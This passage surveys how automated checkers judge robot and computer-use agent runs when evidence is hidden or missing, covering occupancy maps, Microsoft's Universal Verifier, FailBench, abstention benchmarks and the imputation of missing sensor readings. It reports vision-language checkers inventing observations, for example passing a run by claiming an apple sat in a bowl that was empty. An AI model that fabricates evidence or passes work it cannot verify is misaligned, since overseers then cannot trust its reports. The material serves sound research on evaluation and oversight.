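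The closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded did not happen, is justified when an event cannot take effect without being recorded. If an airline's booking system works this way, a missing reservation refutes an agent's claim to have booked a flight, provided the checker queries the right database after the system has finished writing to it. The assumption is almost never justified for a camera recording, because things happen whether or not the camera captures them. A robot's log may include every command sent to the gripper but not every change in a mug's position. A missing "open" command would then show that the controller never sent one, but a missing position entry would not show that the mug stayed still.

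### Maps that record where a robot has looked

A robot planning a path through a room needs to know which parts are empty. If its sensor has registered nothing at some spot, the spot may be empty or the sensor may never have reached it. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) presented mapping software that distinguishes these cases, and researchers still build on it, as in *Parallel OctoMapping* (2026).

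OctoMap divides space into small cubes. When a laser beam hits a surface, the software marks the cube at the end of the beam as occupied and the cubes along its path as free. A cube that no beam has reached has no entry and counts as unknown. If the map stored only occupied cubes, a missing entry could mean free or unobserved, and a robot using the map might plan a path through space it had never scanned.

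The software also keeps a probability that each observed cube is occupied and updates it by Bayes' rule. If the probability starts at 0.5 and each beam passing through the cube halves the odds, three beams bring the probability down to about 0.11. A cube behind the robot's arm receives no beams, so its status does not change, however long the sensor runs.

*UFOMap* (2020) stores unknown space explicitly, whereas the earlier OctoMap leaves it implicit in missing entries. *Efficient Global Occupancy Mapping for Mobile Robots using OpenVDB* (2022) uses separate thresholds for free and occupied cells, so a cell that the sensor has observed can still be classified as neither free nor occupied.

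Checkers rarely keep a record of which space the robot has observed, although it would show them whether "no mug seen" is evidence that the mug is absent. The record would also need time stamps. Suppose the robot scans the empty drawer for a few seconds before it releases the mug, and the map marks the inside as free. The arm then blocks the sensor, the mug drops in, and the drawer closes. The map still shows an empty drawer. Hornung and colleagues point out that, under the plain update rule, a cube observed as free k times must be observed as occupied at least k times before the map counts it as occupied. OctoMap caps the stored values so that fewer observations are enough, but the sensor can't make any inside a closed drawer. Only observations made after the robot let go of the mug can show whether the drawer is empty.

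### Microsoft's verifier for computer use

Agents that work in a web browser often report that something doesn't exist, and a checker has to decide whether to accept the report. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Universal Verifier does this. The verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and uses them to score the run, giving them precedence over the agent's own account. Its output includes a score for how well the agent worked and a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether the agent met the user's goal.

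The verifier's instructions sort an agent's claims by how they relate to the screenshots. Four of the five categories bear on missing evidence:

| Category | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the screenshots show the opposite of the claim. | A booking calendar is visible, but the agent reports that there is no booking system. | Failure |
| Fabrication: the claim has no basis in the evidence. | The agent states a price that appears in no screenshot. | Failure |
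| Omission: the agent did not view everything it needed to, and the missing thing is "commonly known to exist". | The task asks for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. The agent checks the Central Division but never opens the Pacific Division. | Failure |
| Supported inference from absence: no page shows the thing, and it is not commonly known to exist. | No page offers a way to book, and the agent reports that online booking is not available. | Success |

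The agent makes the same claim about booking in two of these examples, and whether the verifier accepts it depends on the screenshots. The hockey example is less clear-cut. The best team may well play in the Central Division, in which case the agent's answer is right. The verifier can fairly fail the agent for not doing the research, but whether the agent named the right team is unknown because the screenshots don't show it.

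Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcomes with human labels on two sets of runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | In-house annotators, 140 runs | Outside annotators, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| False passes, as a share of failed runs | 1% | 8% |
| False fails, as a share of successful runs | 32% | 31% |

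The verifier almost never passes a run that people would fail, but it fails nearly a third of the runs they would pass. WebJudge, an earlier checker, had 22% false passes and 33% false fails on the in-house runs.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since κ between two outside annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. That comparison favors the verifier, because annotators gave the outside labels in the table after reading its verdict and reasoning. Before that, κ was 0.39 between their labels and the verifier and 0.57 between annotators, although raw agreement was about 79% in both cases. On those earlier labels, the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. Annotators then changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the verifier. Some had clearly missed real errors, but seeing a confident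 explanation may also have swayed them. These figures cover the outcome of the whole run, so they don't measure how well the verifier handles omissions.

### Is common knowledge evidence?

Whether something is an omission or a supported inference depends partly on what is "commonly known to exist". That knowledge comes from the model's training rather than the run, so in Bayes' rule it belongs in the prior probability, like the robot's 0.6 chance of success. It can be evidence or a guess, depending on what the checker uses it for.

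In the hockey example, the verifier uses common knowledge to work out where the agent should have looked. The Western Conference has two divisions, so a search of one is incomplete. Anyone can confirm this on the league's website, without guessing which team ranks highest. If the model's knowledge is out of date, for example because the league has reorganised, the verifier may require an unnecessary search and return a false fail.

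Using common knowledge to decide that something is absent is riskier. Suppose half of all restaurants of a certain kind take bookings online. An agent opens every page of one restaurant's site, where it would have spotted a booking button 95% of the time, and sees none. The chance that the restaurant takes online bookings falls to about 5%. If the agent opens only the home page, where it would have spotted the button 40% of the time, the chance is still 38%. If only one such restaurant in ten takes bookings online, checking the home page alone leaves a chance of about 6%. That is nearly as low as after the thorough search, but the chance was only 10% before the agent opened the site. A checker that accepts "no online booking" on this basis is guessing, even if it is usually right.

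The definition of a supported inference partly prevents this by requiring the thing to be missing "across all pages". But if that means all pages in the screenshots, an agent that opened only one page would satisfy it. The checker also needs the total number of relevant pages.

People make such guesses too. In a task about UPS parcel shops, an agent listed services for each location that sounded like normal UPS services, and one of the outside annotators gave it credit. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotator found that no screenshot showed any of the services, and admitted to filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge. The verifier was right to object. But Rosset and colleagues also let an AI agent revise the verifier's instructions, and they kept a change that listed "common knowledge inferences" among the flaws too minor to fail a run. Users may tolerate such inferences,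 but the change allows an unsupported claim to pass because it is plausible.

### Criteria with "all" and "none"

A single observation can show that some mug is in the drawer. Seeing one mug on the table is enough to show that "all the mugs are in the drawer" and "no mug is on the table" are false. But to show that an "all" or "none" criterion is true, the checker must know what is in the whole set and have evidence about every member. Sauron, a recent checker, requires this coverage for both kinds of criterion.

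*15.9 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a university database that lists which students are enrolled in which courses. Without the closed-world assumption that the list is complete, no rule can establish from it that a course is empty, because an unlisted student might be enrolled. The entries themselves don't show whether the list is complete.

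Partial coverage lowers d. If the camera's view includes 60% of the table and the checker detects 95% of the mugs in view, then d = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, assuming a stray mug is equally likely to be anywhere on the table. Seeing no mug then raises the chance of success from the earlier 0.6 to 0.78, again assuming that every failure leaves a mug on the table. The first assumption often fails because the arm blocks the camera's view of the area where it has just been working, which is also where a dropped mug is most likely to be. The true d may therefore be much lower than the share of the table in view.

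*Missing data as data* makes the same point about coverage, using burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare. The same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence, and neither report proves that there were no burglaries in the city. The rule of three has the same limit. Finding no defects in 300 sampled items suggests that at most 1% of all items are defective, which helps estimate the defect rate but doesn't satisfy a criterion of "no defects".

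Criteria such as "the cheapest" or "the highest-ranked" make a claim about every option without using the word "all". An offer is the cheapest only if all the others cost at least as much. Another of the Microsoft tasks was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, and an annotator was inclined to trust the result. The verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the list, which was enough to show that the agent had failed. To pass a different choice, the verifier would have needed evidence about every car that met the conditions, including any on pages of results that the agent never opened.

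## How vision models answer when the evidence is hidden

A vision-language model given the recording of the mug run has to give some answer about a mug that no frame shows. It may report that the arm blocks the view, or guess from what usually happens when a gripper opens over a drawer. It may also make an *invented observation*, a statement that describes something in the scene that no frame supports. A reader can discount a guess such as "The mug is probably in the drawer." But anyone who audits the verdict will take "The mug is visible in the drawer" for evidence, and that statement is an invented observation even if the mug did land there.

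### Verdicts on robot recordings

FailBench tests checkers on 2,197 recorded robot attempts, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues drew them from twelve collections of real recordings and two simulators, and kept the original collectors' labels. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally during ordinary operation. This matters because a staged or edited failure can contain traces of how it was made, and a model may learn to recognise those traces instead of the failure.

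Of the thirteen checkers, Gemini 3 Flash had the best average balanced accuracy at 0.77, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B-it at 0.75. Scores varied much more between sources than between those two checkers. On RoboFAC, where people had staged errors such as a bad grasp or a misplaced object, the best checker scored 0.95. On REASSEMBLE, which records the assembly of small parts on a task board, no checker scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, and the mean was 0.52. Success there depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg has gone all the way into its hole, which may occupy a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that checkers handle errors of object identity well and errors of contact badly, but they present this as an interpretation of the examples they looked at, since they did not label the whole benchmark by this distinction.

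All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two of them by only a few thousandths. RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of the attempts in their test set were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well.

Gemma-4-31B-it invented an observation in its written reasoning. A robot carrying an apple to a bowl drops the apple about 63 seconds into the recording. Nothing blocks the view, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. In its verification step, the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl, and it passed the run.

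In a second case, a gripper never grasped the grapes it was meant to pick up. They appear to be between the jaws in one camera view, but two others show them still on the table. The model had all three views, wrote that "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws", and passed the run. It relied on the misleading view and disregarded the two that ruled out a grasp, so it did not, strictly speaking, invent the observation.

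The case most similar to the mug is a toy left at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning includes the right question, "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?", but no answer, and the verdict is again "success". For a failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." This infers success from a lack of evidence of failure, without considering how likely the model was to notice a failure.

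Navasardyan and colleagues infer from such cases that models lean towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. They call the bias systematic in their abstract, but acknowledge in the appendix that their inspection followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors, drew mostly on one model, and supports no statistical claim. The scores are mixed. Of 30 recordings that were all failures, Gemini 3 Flash judged 18 successful in the main comparison and 13 in a rerun, whereas two other checkers nearly always answer "failure". Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so its errors don't come from spending too little reasoning on the hard cases.

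### Cropping to the decisive region

When the decisive detail is small, a checker might do better if it sees less of the rest of the scene. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this in two steps. First, a model received four frames and the task sentence, but not the outcome, and returned one rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. The checker then judged the recording cropped to that rectangle, with the same prompt and settings as before. They did not crop views from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist.

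With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015). One simulated source gained almost 11 percentage points, but three of the thirteen scored sources got worse, and contact-rich assembly rose only from 0.567 to 0.591. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked nearly as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop didn't help further, so the benefit seems to come from removing distractions. A majority vote of the three best checkers scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, which is a similar gain at about three times the cost.

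Neither method can supply evidence the camera never recorded. In the mug run, a rectangle around the drawer would contain the robot's forearm and then a closed drawer front.

FailBench also cannot show whether a checker abstains when it should. The question allowed only two answers. The team also left out attempts that the sources had labelled "suboptimal" or "partial progress", inspected about a quarter of the rest, and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it leaves no item on which "unknown" would be the correct verdict.

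### What models do when nobody mentions abstaining

The studies that do test abstention use general questions about images and video rather than verdicts on robots. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, built a question set, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. Half of its 1,852 questions cannot be answered from the photograph. Models wrote the questions, and a filter removed those whose wording alone revealed whether they were answerable. A manual check of 100 test items found that 93% were correctly annotated.

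He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models on the 300 test questions in two ways. In the first, the model received only the photograph and the question. In the second, it had to judge, yes or no, whether the question was answerable.

| Average share of questions | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, declined when answering directly | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| Unanswerable, flagged when asked about answerability | 78.0% | 94.9% |
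| Answerable, wrongly declined when answering directly | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Answerable, wrongly flagged when asked about answerability | 22.8% | 31.6% |

Asking the explicit question exposes most of the gaps, but it also means rejecting between a fifth and a third of the questions that can be answered from the photograph.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models answering questions about video. Its benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 clips of everyday activity. Annotators sorted the questions by how much evidence the frames give. The frames are enough to answer 661. For 429, which the team calls guessable, the answer is out of sight but visible clues narrow it down. For the other 631, the frames don't help, because the answer is out of frame, behind something, too small, blurred, or before or after the clip.

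When a plain prompt asked for a brief answer based only on the video, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 47.9% of the unanswerable questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 39.4%, and the eight open models declined between 2.9% and 26.5%. When a second prompt allowed a direct answer, a hedged guess or a refusal, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 28 to 85 percentage points, reaching 78.0% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 86.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On questions about gaps in space, such as an arm blocking the view of a drawer, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84%, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 92%, and the open models declined between 25% and 91%.

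In one silent clip, someone turns their head for a reason that is out of frame. Both responses that Zhang and colleagues print attribute the turn to a sound, a plausible but invented observation.

On the guessable questions, ClueProbe rewards a hedged guess and counts a refusal as an error. For a checker, a refusal that mentioned the clue would be fine, and a definite answer would be the damaging response. For example, if the gripper comes up empty after the drawer has closed, that is a clue to where the mug went, but it fits both a mug in the drawer and a mug behind the cabinet, so the verdict on the criterion is still "unknown". Under the plain prompt, every model gave a definite answer to at least 92.8% of the guessable questions.

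### Offering "cannot determine"

If a prompt that permits abstention helps this much, the next thing to know is whether models then abstain on the right questions. A different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested this in computer-generated rooms, where they could control exactly how much of an object was in view. They placed a piece of furniture between the camera and a target object and rendered the scene with and without it. The visible share of the target is then

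visible share = target pixels with the blocker / target pixels without it

They counted a target as fully occluded if less than 5% of it was visible, so questions about it, such as its size or its position relative to another object, could not be answered from the image. For partly occluded targets, they kept only questions that human reviewers could still answer. This left 5,928 questions. In the prompt, they instructed the models to choose "Cannot determine" if the image lacked sufficient evidence.

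Two measures describe the result. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. None of the eight models exceeded 55% on both. Gemini-3.0-Flash came closest, with a precision of 61.8% and a recall of 51.4%. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, these rates correspond to the following counts in every 1,000 questions:

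| Model | Abstentions on the 220 unanswerable questions | Abstentions on the 780 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 140 | 194 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 113 | 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 109 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 11 |

GPT-4o found the most unanswerable questions but also abstained on a quarter of the answerable ones. GPT-5-mini rarely abstained. A stricter prompt, which made the model first consider whether the evidence was sufficient and the viewpoint reliable, mostly raised recall on unanswerable questions while lowering accuracy on answerable ones. GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Fine-tuning on such scenes improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both kinds of question. On a held-out set, its scores rose from 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable questions and from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable ones. The test scenes came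 from the same artificial world as the training scenes, so the gain will probably be smaller in a real kitchen.

The models did well when asked only whether the target was visible. But they could detect an obstruction and still answer a question that depended on what it hid. In the mug example, a checker might correctly report that the arm covers the drawer and still mark criterion 1 as passed.

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) tests questions about visibility with pairs of photographs of the same scene, taken before and after one physical change, such as moving a blocking object or changing the distance to a sign. For example, the correct answer to whether a room number is clearly visible might change from "no" in the first photograph to "yes" in the second. When GPT-4o got the first photograph right, it also got the second right in 80% of cases, compared with 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31% for the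 small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. A checker with Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy would often fail to notice that an arm blocking a drawer had moved out of the way.

The models in Tripathi's study could also abstain, but each of the 300 scored items has a definite answer, so the results measure only needless abstention. GPT-5 abstained on 78 items and GPT-4o on 16. Converted to counts, GPT-5 gave 189 right answers and 33 wrong ones, and GPT-4o gave 236 and 48. GPT-5, the more cautious model, therefore gave about three fewer correct answers for every error it avoided (47 against 15). This comparison is rough because the two models may find different items hard.

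### A blank image is a poor test

ClueProbe suggests that testing a checker on a black video would overstate its ability to return "unknown". Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined to answer for 73% and 43% of blank clips, but for only 40% and 27% of a sample of natural clips that lacked the answer. Unlike a blank clip, a natural clip with one decisive thing out of sight looks like any other input.

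Two models declined fewer of the unanswerable questions when they received no video at all. GPT-6.1 Terra's refusal rate fell from 47.9% with a video to 5.2% without one, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 39.4% to 15.8%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the refusals come from looking through a video and not finding the answer, so having no video does not trigger them. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, gave the same answer to one question, "guitar", whether it received the right video, no video, a blank clip or an unrelated clip.

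Results were similar for the computer-generated rooms. On a sample of 150 unanswerable questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash abstained on 84 when it had the image and on 74 when it had only the text. In the other 76 text-only cases, it chose an answer about objects in an image it had never received. A checker whose image upload silently fails could likewise return an ordinary-looking verdict instead of a check error.

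An evaluator has to record runs with an arm in front of the camera to find out how a checker handles that case.

### Several cameras

More cameras give a checker more evidence, but it also has to combine the views correctly, as the grapes example shows. If a camera on the robot's wrist shows the mug and the fixed camera does not, the two views may conflict, or the mug may be where the fixed camera can't see it.

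*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision models can tell when two photographs of a real place contradict each other. The researchers took two views of a scene and used an image generator to add an object or a visual artefact to one of them. In half of the 300 pairs, both cameras covered the altered region, so the addition's absence from the other view was a contradiction. In the rest, only one camera could see the region, so the pair was consistent. The twelve models tested had accuracies from 47.0% to 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them answered "yes", meaning consistent, to every pair.

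The models showed the same weakness when counting objects across views. When both views contained the same objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in 81.5% of cases. When each view contained an object that the other lacked, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, which was still the highest of the twelve models. Most of the models did far better at judging which of two objects was closer to a third, where GPT-5.5 reached 92.7%. They seem to have trouble working out what each camera could have seen, which a checker must do before it can treat an object's absence from one view as evidence.

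### Why models answer anyway

The yes-or-no format is part of the explanation. The large effect of the second ClueProbe prompt suggests that checkers limited to two answers waste an ability the model has. But the format can't explain everything, because GPT-5-mini answered 92% of the unanswerable questions in the generated rooms even though every question had a "Cannot determine" option. Removing the multiple-choice layout also made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a single word instead, with "unsure" allowed, Gemini-2.5-Flash abstained on 56.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 56.0% when it was given options.

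Another explanation is that models fall back on what usually happens. In ClueProbe, they reached the answer that the clues supported on 76.8% of the guessable questions with the video and 47.6% without it, so general expectations alone often led to that answer. Guessing is especially easy on "why" questions, because there is nearly always a plausible reason for what people do. Even with the option to refuse, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B declined only 27% of the unanswerable "why" questions, compared with 80% of the other unanswerable questions from the same source. FailBench shows a similar error in a robotic task. Gemma-4-31B-it judged that a bolt had been inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway, as if a good approach implied a good result.

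When the frames contain the answer, the models do use them rather than relying on expectations alone. On ClueProbe questions of this kind, removing the video cut accuracy from between 83% and 98% to between 24% and 42%. The problem is that the models answer in the same confident tone when the frames don't contain the answer.

A model's internal states may reflect missing evidence even when its answer does not. To look for such a signal, He and Chen recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and averaged them separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. They then scored new questions by their position along the direction from one average to the other. At one late layer, the score ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time. This held while the model was answering directly, even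 when the direction came from a different prompt that asked whether the question was answerable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite TRAPSBench, a benchmark of synthetic physics videos, for a similar finding.

He and Chen then trained the model to output an explicit "answer" or "abstain" decision before anything else. On VAD-R, the retrained model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 86.33% of the time, up from 56.67% before. On two other sets of unanswerable questions, it chose correctly only 55% to 57% of the time, so the signal may be partly specific to the way VAD-R's questions were made. More generally, a signal that researchers can read out of a model need not play any part in its answers, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues caution about their own probes of hidden states.

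ClueProbe offers indirect evidence that the clues were already reaching the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B. Fine-tuning changed only that part, not the part that processes images. With 147 examples of a hedged guess among the training data, the model's rate of appropriate guesses rose from 1.6% to 40.4%, and it rose as much on videos from a source absent from the training data. In a parallel run with refusals in place of those guesses, the model learned to refuse 91.6% of the guessable questions, and its refusals of answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%.

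The internal signal would explain why asking a model directly whether a question can be answered works so much better than waiting for it to flag the problem. It does not explain why the signal fails to affect ordinary answers. He and Chen suggest that training mostly rewards giving an answer, which is plausible, but they did not test this. Scoring rules that reward guessing could have the same effect.

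### From general questions to robot verdicts

Among these studies, only FailBench tests models as judges of agents, and it has no "unknown" answer. The abstention results come from household videos, photographs and artificial rooms. Models from many families tended to answer without evidence in all three settings, so robot checkers probably do too, though their rates may differ.

A robot checker's question normally names a possible outcome, as in "Is the mug in the drawer?" rather than "Where is the mug?" ClueProbe tests the effect of suggesting a wrong answer when the right one is not visible. Under the plain prompt, three open models adopted the wrong answer in 19% to 73% of cases. GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 11%, and both declined to answer more often than they had without the suggestion. Results from neutral questions may therefore overstate how well a small open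 model would work as a checker, and might understate how well the strongest closed models would.

Prompts also differ, since the 11.4% in VAD-R comes from models that were not told they could abstain, and a careful developer would tell a checker that it could. The figures for prompts that permit abstention, including the needless abstentions, are a better guide to how such a checker would behave.

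The frequency of missing evidence also matters, because the test sets contain far more unanswerable questions than a well-placed camera would produce. In the generated rooms, Gemini-3.0-Flash abstained on 51.4% of unanswerable questions and about 9% of answerable ones. If it judged 1,000 robot runs at the same rates, and the arm hid the decisive moment in 50 of them, it would return "unknown" for about 26 of those 50 runs and about 85 of the other 950. Roughly three out of four "unknown" verdicts would be for runs where the recording shows the outcome, and about 24 runs with no visible outcome would still receive a pass or a fail.

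## Filling gaps in measurements with estimates

In a log, an estimate of a missing sensor reading looks like any other number, so it is harder to question than a vision model's written guess about a hidden mug. The force sensor in the mug run sent nothing for two seconds, which left 100 readings missing. Software can leave those places empty or fill them with zeros, the last reading, an average or a model's predictions. Statisticians call this substitution *imputation*. How much harm it does depends on why the readings are missing and what people use the numbers for.

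### Three reasons why a reading may be missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds. The textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale, but a force sensor works just as well.

Data are *missing completely at random* if every value has the same chance of being lost. One textbook gives the example of a scale with a flat battery. Another example would be a robot's force sensor whose radio link drops readings at the same rate whatever the robot is doing. The gaps reduce precision somewhat, but the remaining readings are still a fair sample.

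Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded information. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but the analysis can account for this if someone recorded the surface. Suppose the force sensor's cable bends when the arm reaches for a low drawer, so the sensor misses the peak force in half of those runs but in only a tenth of the runs at a high drawer. The true peaks average 16 newtons at the low drawer and 10 at the high one. After 100 runs at each, the recorded peaks average (50 × 16 + 90 × 10) / 140 = 12.1 newtons, although the true average is 13. Filling each gap with the average recorded peak for the same drawer gives 13.

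Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded data. For example, a scale may fail more often under heavy objects. A force sensor may cut out above 18 newtons because a hard squeeze draws so much current that the supply voltage drops and the sensor restarts.

The log alone usually can't show whether readings are missing at random, because that depends on the missing values. The readings around a gap may give a hint. In a slow squeeze, they would climb towards 18 newtons before the gap, whereas the mug run has 12 newtons before the gap and 13 after it. But a sudden jolt could carry the force past 18 newtons in the fiftieth of a second between two readings. Engineers can investigate further by putting the sensor on a bench, pressing on it with known forces and noting when it stops reporting, an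 option that medical researchers mostly lack.

### A sensor that cuts out above 18 newtons

Suppose the sensor does cut out above 18 newtons, and the software stores a peak only for runs with an unbroken force record. Out of ten runs, seven have stored peaks, which are 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 16 newtons. The three lost peaks are 19, 22 and 25 newtons, so two runs broke the 20-newton limit.

The stored peaks average 12 newtons. If the software fills the three gaps with 12, all ten runs pass. This method would hide every violation, because any force above 20 newtons is also above 18 and so is never logged.

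Repeating the last reading across a gap, or drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of it, fills the gap with values inside the range that the sensor recorded. The highest value in the filled record is therefore still the highest recorded value. For a criterion with an upper limit, these methods can turn an unknown into a pass but can never reveal a violation.

Filling in a single value also makes the data look less varied than they are:

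| Peaks used | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten true peaks | 15.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| The seven stored peaks | 12.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| The seven stored peaks and three filled-in 12s | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

The standard deviation is the square root of

Σ(x − average)² / (n − 1)

A filled-in 12 equals the average, so it adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but it raises n. The sum stays at 42 while n − 1 goes from 6 to 9. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated average, therefore drops by about a third without any new measurements. This happens even if the gaps are completely random. The textbook section *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* fills gaps the same way in a real set of daily ozone readings, about a quarter of them missing, and the standard deviation falls from 33 to 28.7.

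Leaving out the three runs would be no better, because the result would then be seven passes out of seven. If bench tests have confirmed that only a force above 18 newtons silences the sensor, the right entry for each lost peak is "above 18". That is enough to count the three runs as failures if the limit is 15 newtons, but if the limit is 20, they are unknown.

### Readings below the detection limit

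Environmental chemists have the reverse problem. Their instruments can't reliably measure a pollutant below a concentration called the detection limit, so a laboratory reports a sample below it as a *non-detect*, for example "<2". The usual practice has been to replace each non-detect with a fraction of the limit, often half. Helsel (2006) argued in *Fabricating data* that this practice produces poor statistics, commonly obscures real patterns, and is generally unacceptable in scientific research.

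Helsel (2022), in *Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics*, gives two examples of replacing values below a detection limit with half that limit. In the first, 60% of the values were below a limit of 2, and replacing them all with 1 reduced the standard deviation from 1.02 to 0.84. In the second, the data had two detection limits, 3 and 1, so the replacements were 1.5 and 0.5. These formed two flat lines on the graph, and the correlation between the variables fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

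Substitution can also create a pattern unrelated to the pollutant. Detection limits tend to fall over the years, so values set at half the detection limit fall too. A statistical test may then find a downward trend in a river where the concentration has stayed the same for 20 years. Similarly, if a robotics laboratory filled each gap with its sensor's upper limit, grip forces would seem to rise once it bought a sensor with a wider range.

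Helsel's most practically important example uses measurements of the pesticide thiamethoxam in pollen, from a programme monitoring beehives in Ontario. He asked whether the concentration differed between two stages of crop growth. When he replaced each non-detect with half the detection limit, a standard t-test gave p = 0.059, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A test that treated each non-detect only as "below the limit" found strong evidence of a difference. Such tests come from other fields, including the study of survival times, where a researcher may know that a patient lived for at least five years but not how much longer.

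Helsel reports that substituting half the limit estimates the mean reasonably well when there is only one detection limit, though its bias for the median was about 4.5 times that of a better method. Cameron, in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental Data*, points out that half the limit would be the expected average if the non-detects were spread evenly between zero and the limit. He proposes random draws in place of the fixed value, and doubts that the assumptions of more sophisticated methods always hold. According to *Nondetects, Detection Limits, and the Probability of Detection* (1991), measurements are imprecise and often too low, so a non-detect doesn't prove that the true concentration was below the limit. Similarly, a missing sensor reading doesn't prove that the force was above 18 newtons if a loose cable can also cause one.

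Another approach is to choose the substitute based on what is at stake. EMC, the emission-measurement group of the US Environmental Protection Agency, advised using a value between zero and the limit, chosen according to the potential effect of the decision. This is a reasonable policy, but entering 30 newtons for the mug's missing peak, to be on the safe side, only settles how to treat the unknown value and provides no information about the grasp.

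### Repeating the last reading

When a sensor stops reporting, robot controllers often reuse its last value. This makes sense for control, because the controller needs a number at every instant and the reading from a fiftieth of a second ago is probably close. But if the log stores the reused value, a two-second gap in a gripper's force readings becomes 100 readings of, for example, exactly 12 newtons. The only visible sign of the gap may be that these values don't fluctuate as real readings would.

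Medical researchers call the same method *last observation carried forward*. When a patient leaves a trial early, the researchers use the patient's last recorded score as the final one. In *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial*, Persaud, Meaney and colleagues (2018) reanalysed a trial in which using this method determined whether the result was statistically significant. The trial assigned 140 women to the drug and 140 to a placebo for two weeks. On the last day, only 101 women in the drug group and 86 in the placebo group supplied a symptom score.

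| Treatment of missing scores | Extra improvement with the drug, on a 13-point scale | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last observation carried forward | 0.73 | 0.21 to 1.25 | 0.006 |
| Only women with complete data | 0.38 | −0.08 to 0.84 | 0.107 |

Symptoms eased in both groups during the trial, so an early score was usually worse than a final score would have been. Because the placebo group had more missing scores, the method put more of these early scores into that group's final result, which made the drug look better.

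The complete data can't be taken as the truth either, because the women who stayed may have differed from those who left. Persaud and colleagues tried seven analyses in all, and every one favoured the drug, by 0.31 to 0.73 points, far less than the 3 points the trial's plan had anticipated. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug based on this trial, and its medical reviewer accepted the figure of 0.73. Health Canada reviewed the trial in 2016, listed the carried-forward scores among several problems, and called the results "not definitive".

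The method can be too lenient in some trials, although researchers long regarded it as cautious because it gives a treatment no credit for improvements that nobody saw. *Assessment of cognitive safety in clinical drug development* considers trials that look for harm to memory or attention. The patients whom the drug affects most may be the ones who miss the later tests, so carrying forward their earlier scores tends to hide the harm. *Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research* makes a similar point about treatments meant to slow a decline, as in Alzheimer's disease, where an old score dates from before the patient got worse. Checking the mug's force limit is also a search for harm, so a carried-forward reading can only help the robot.

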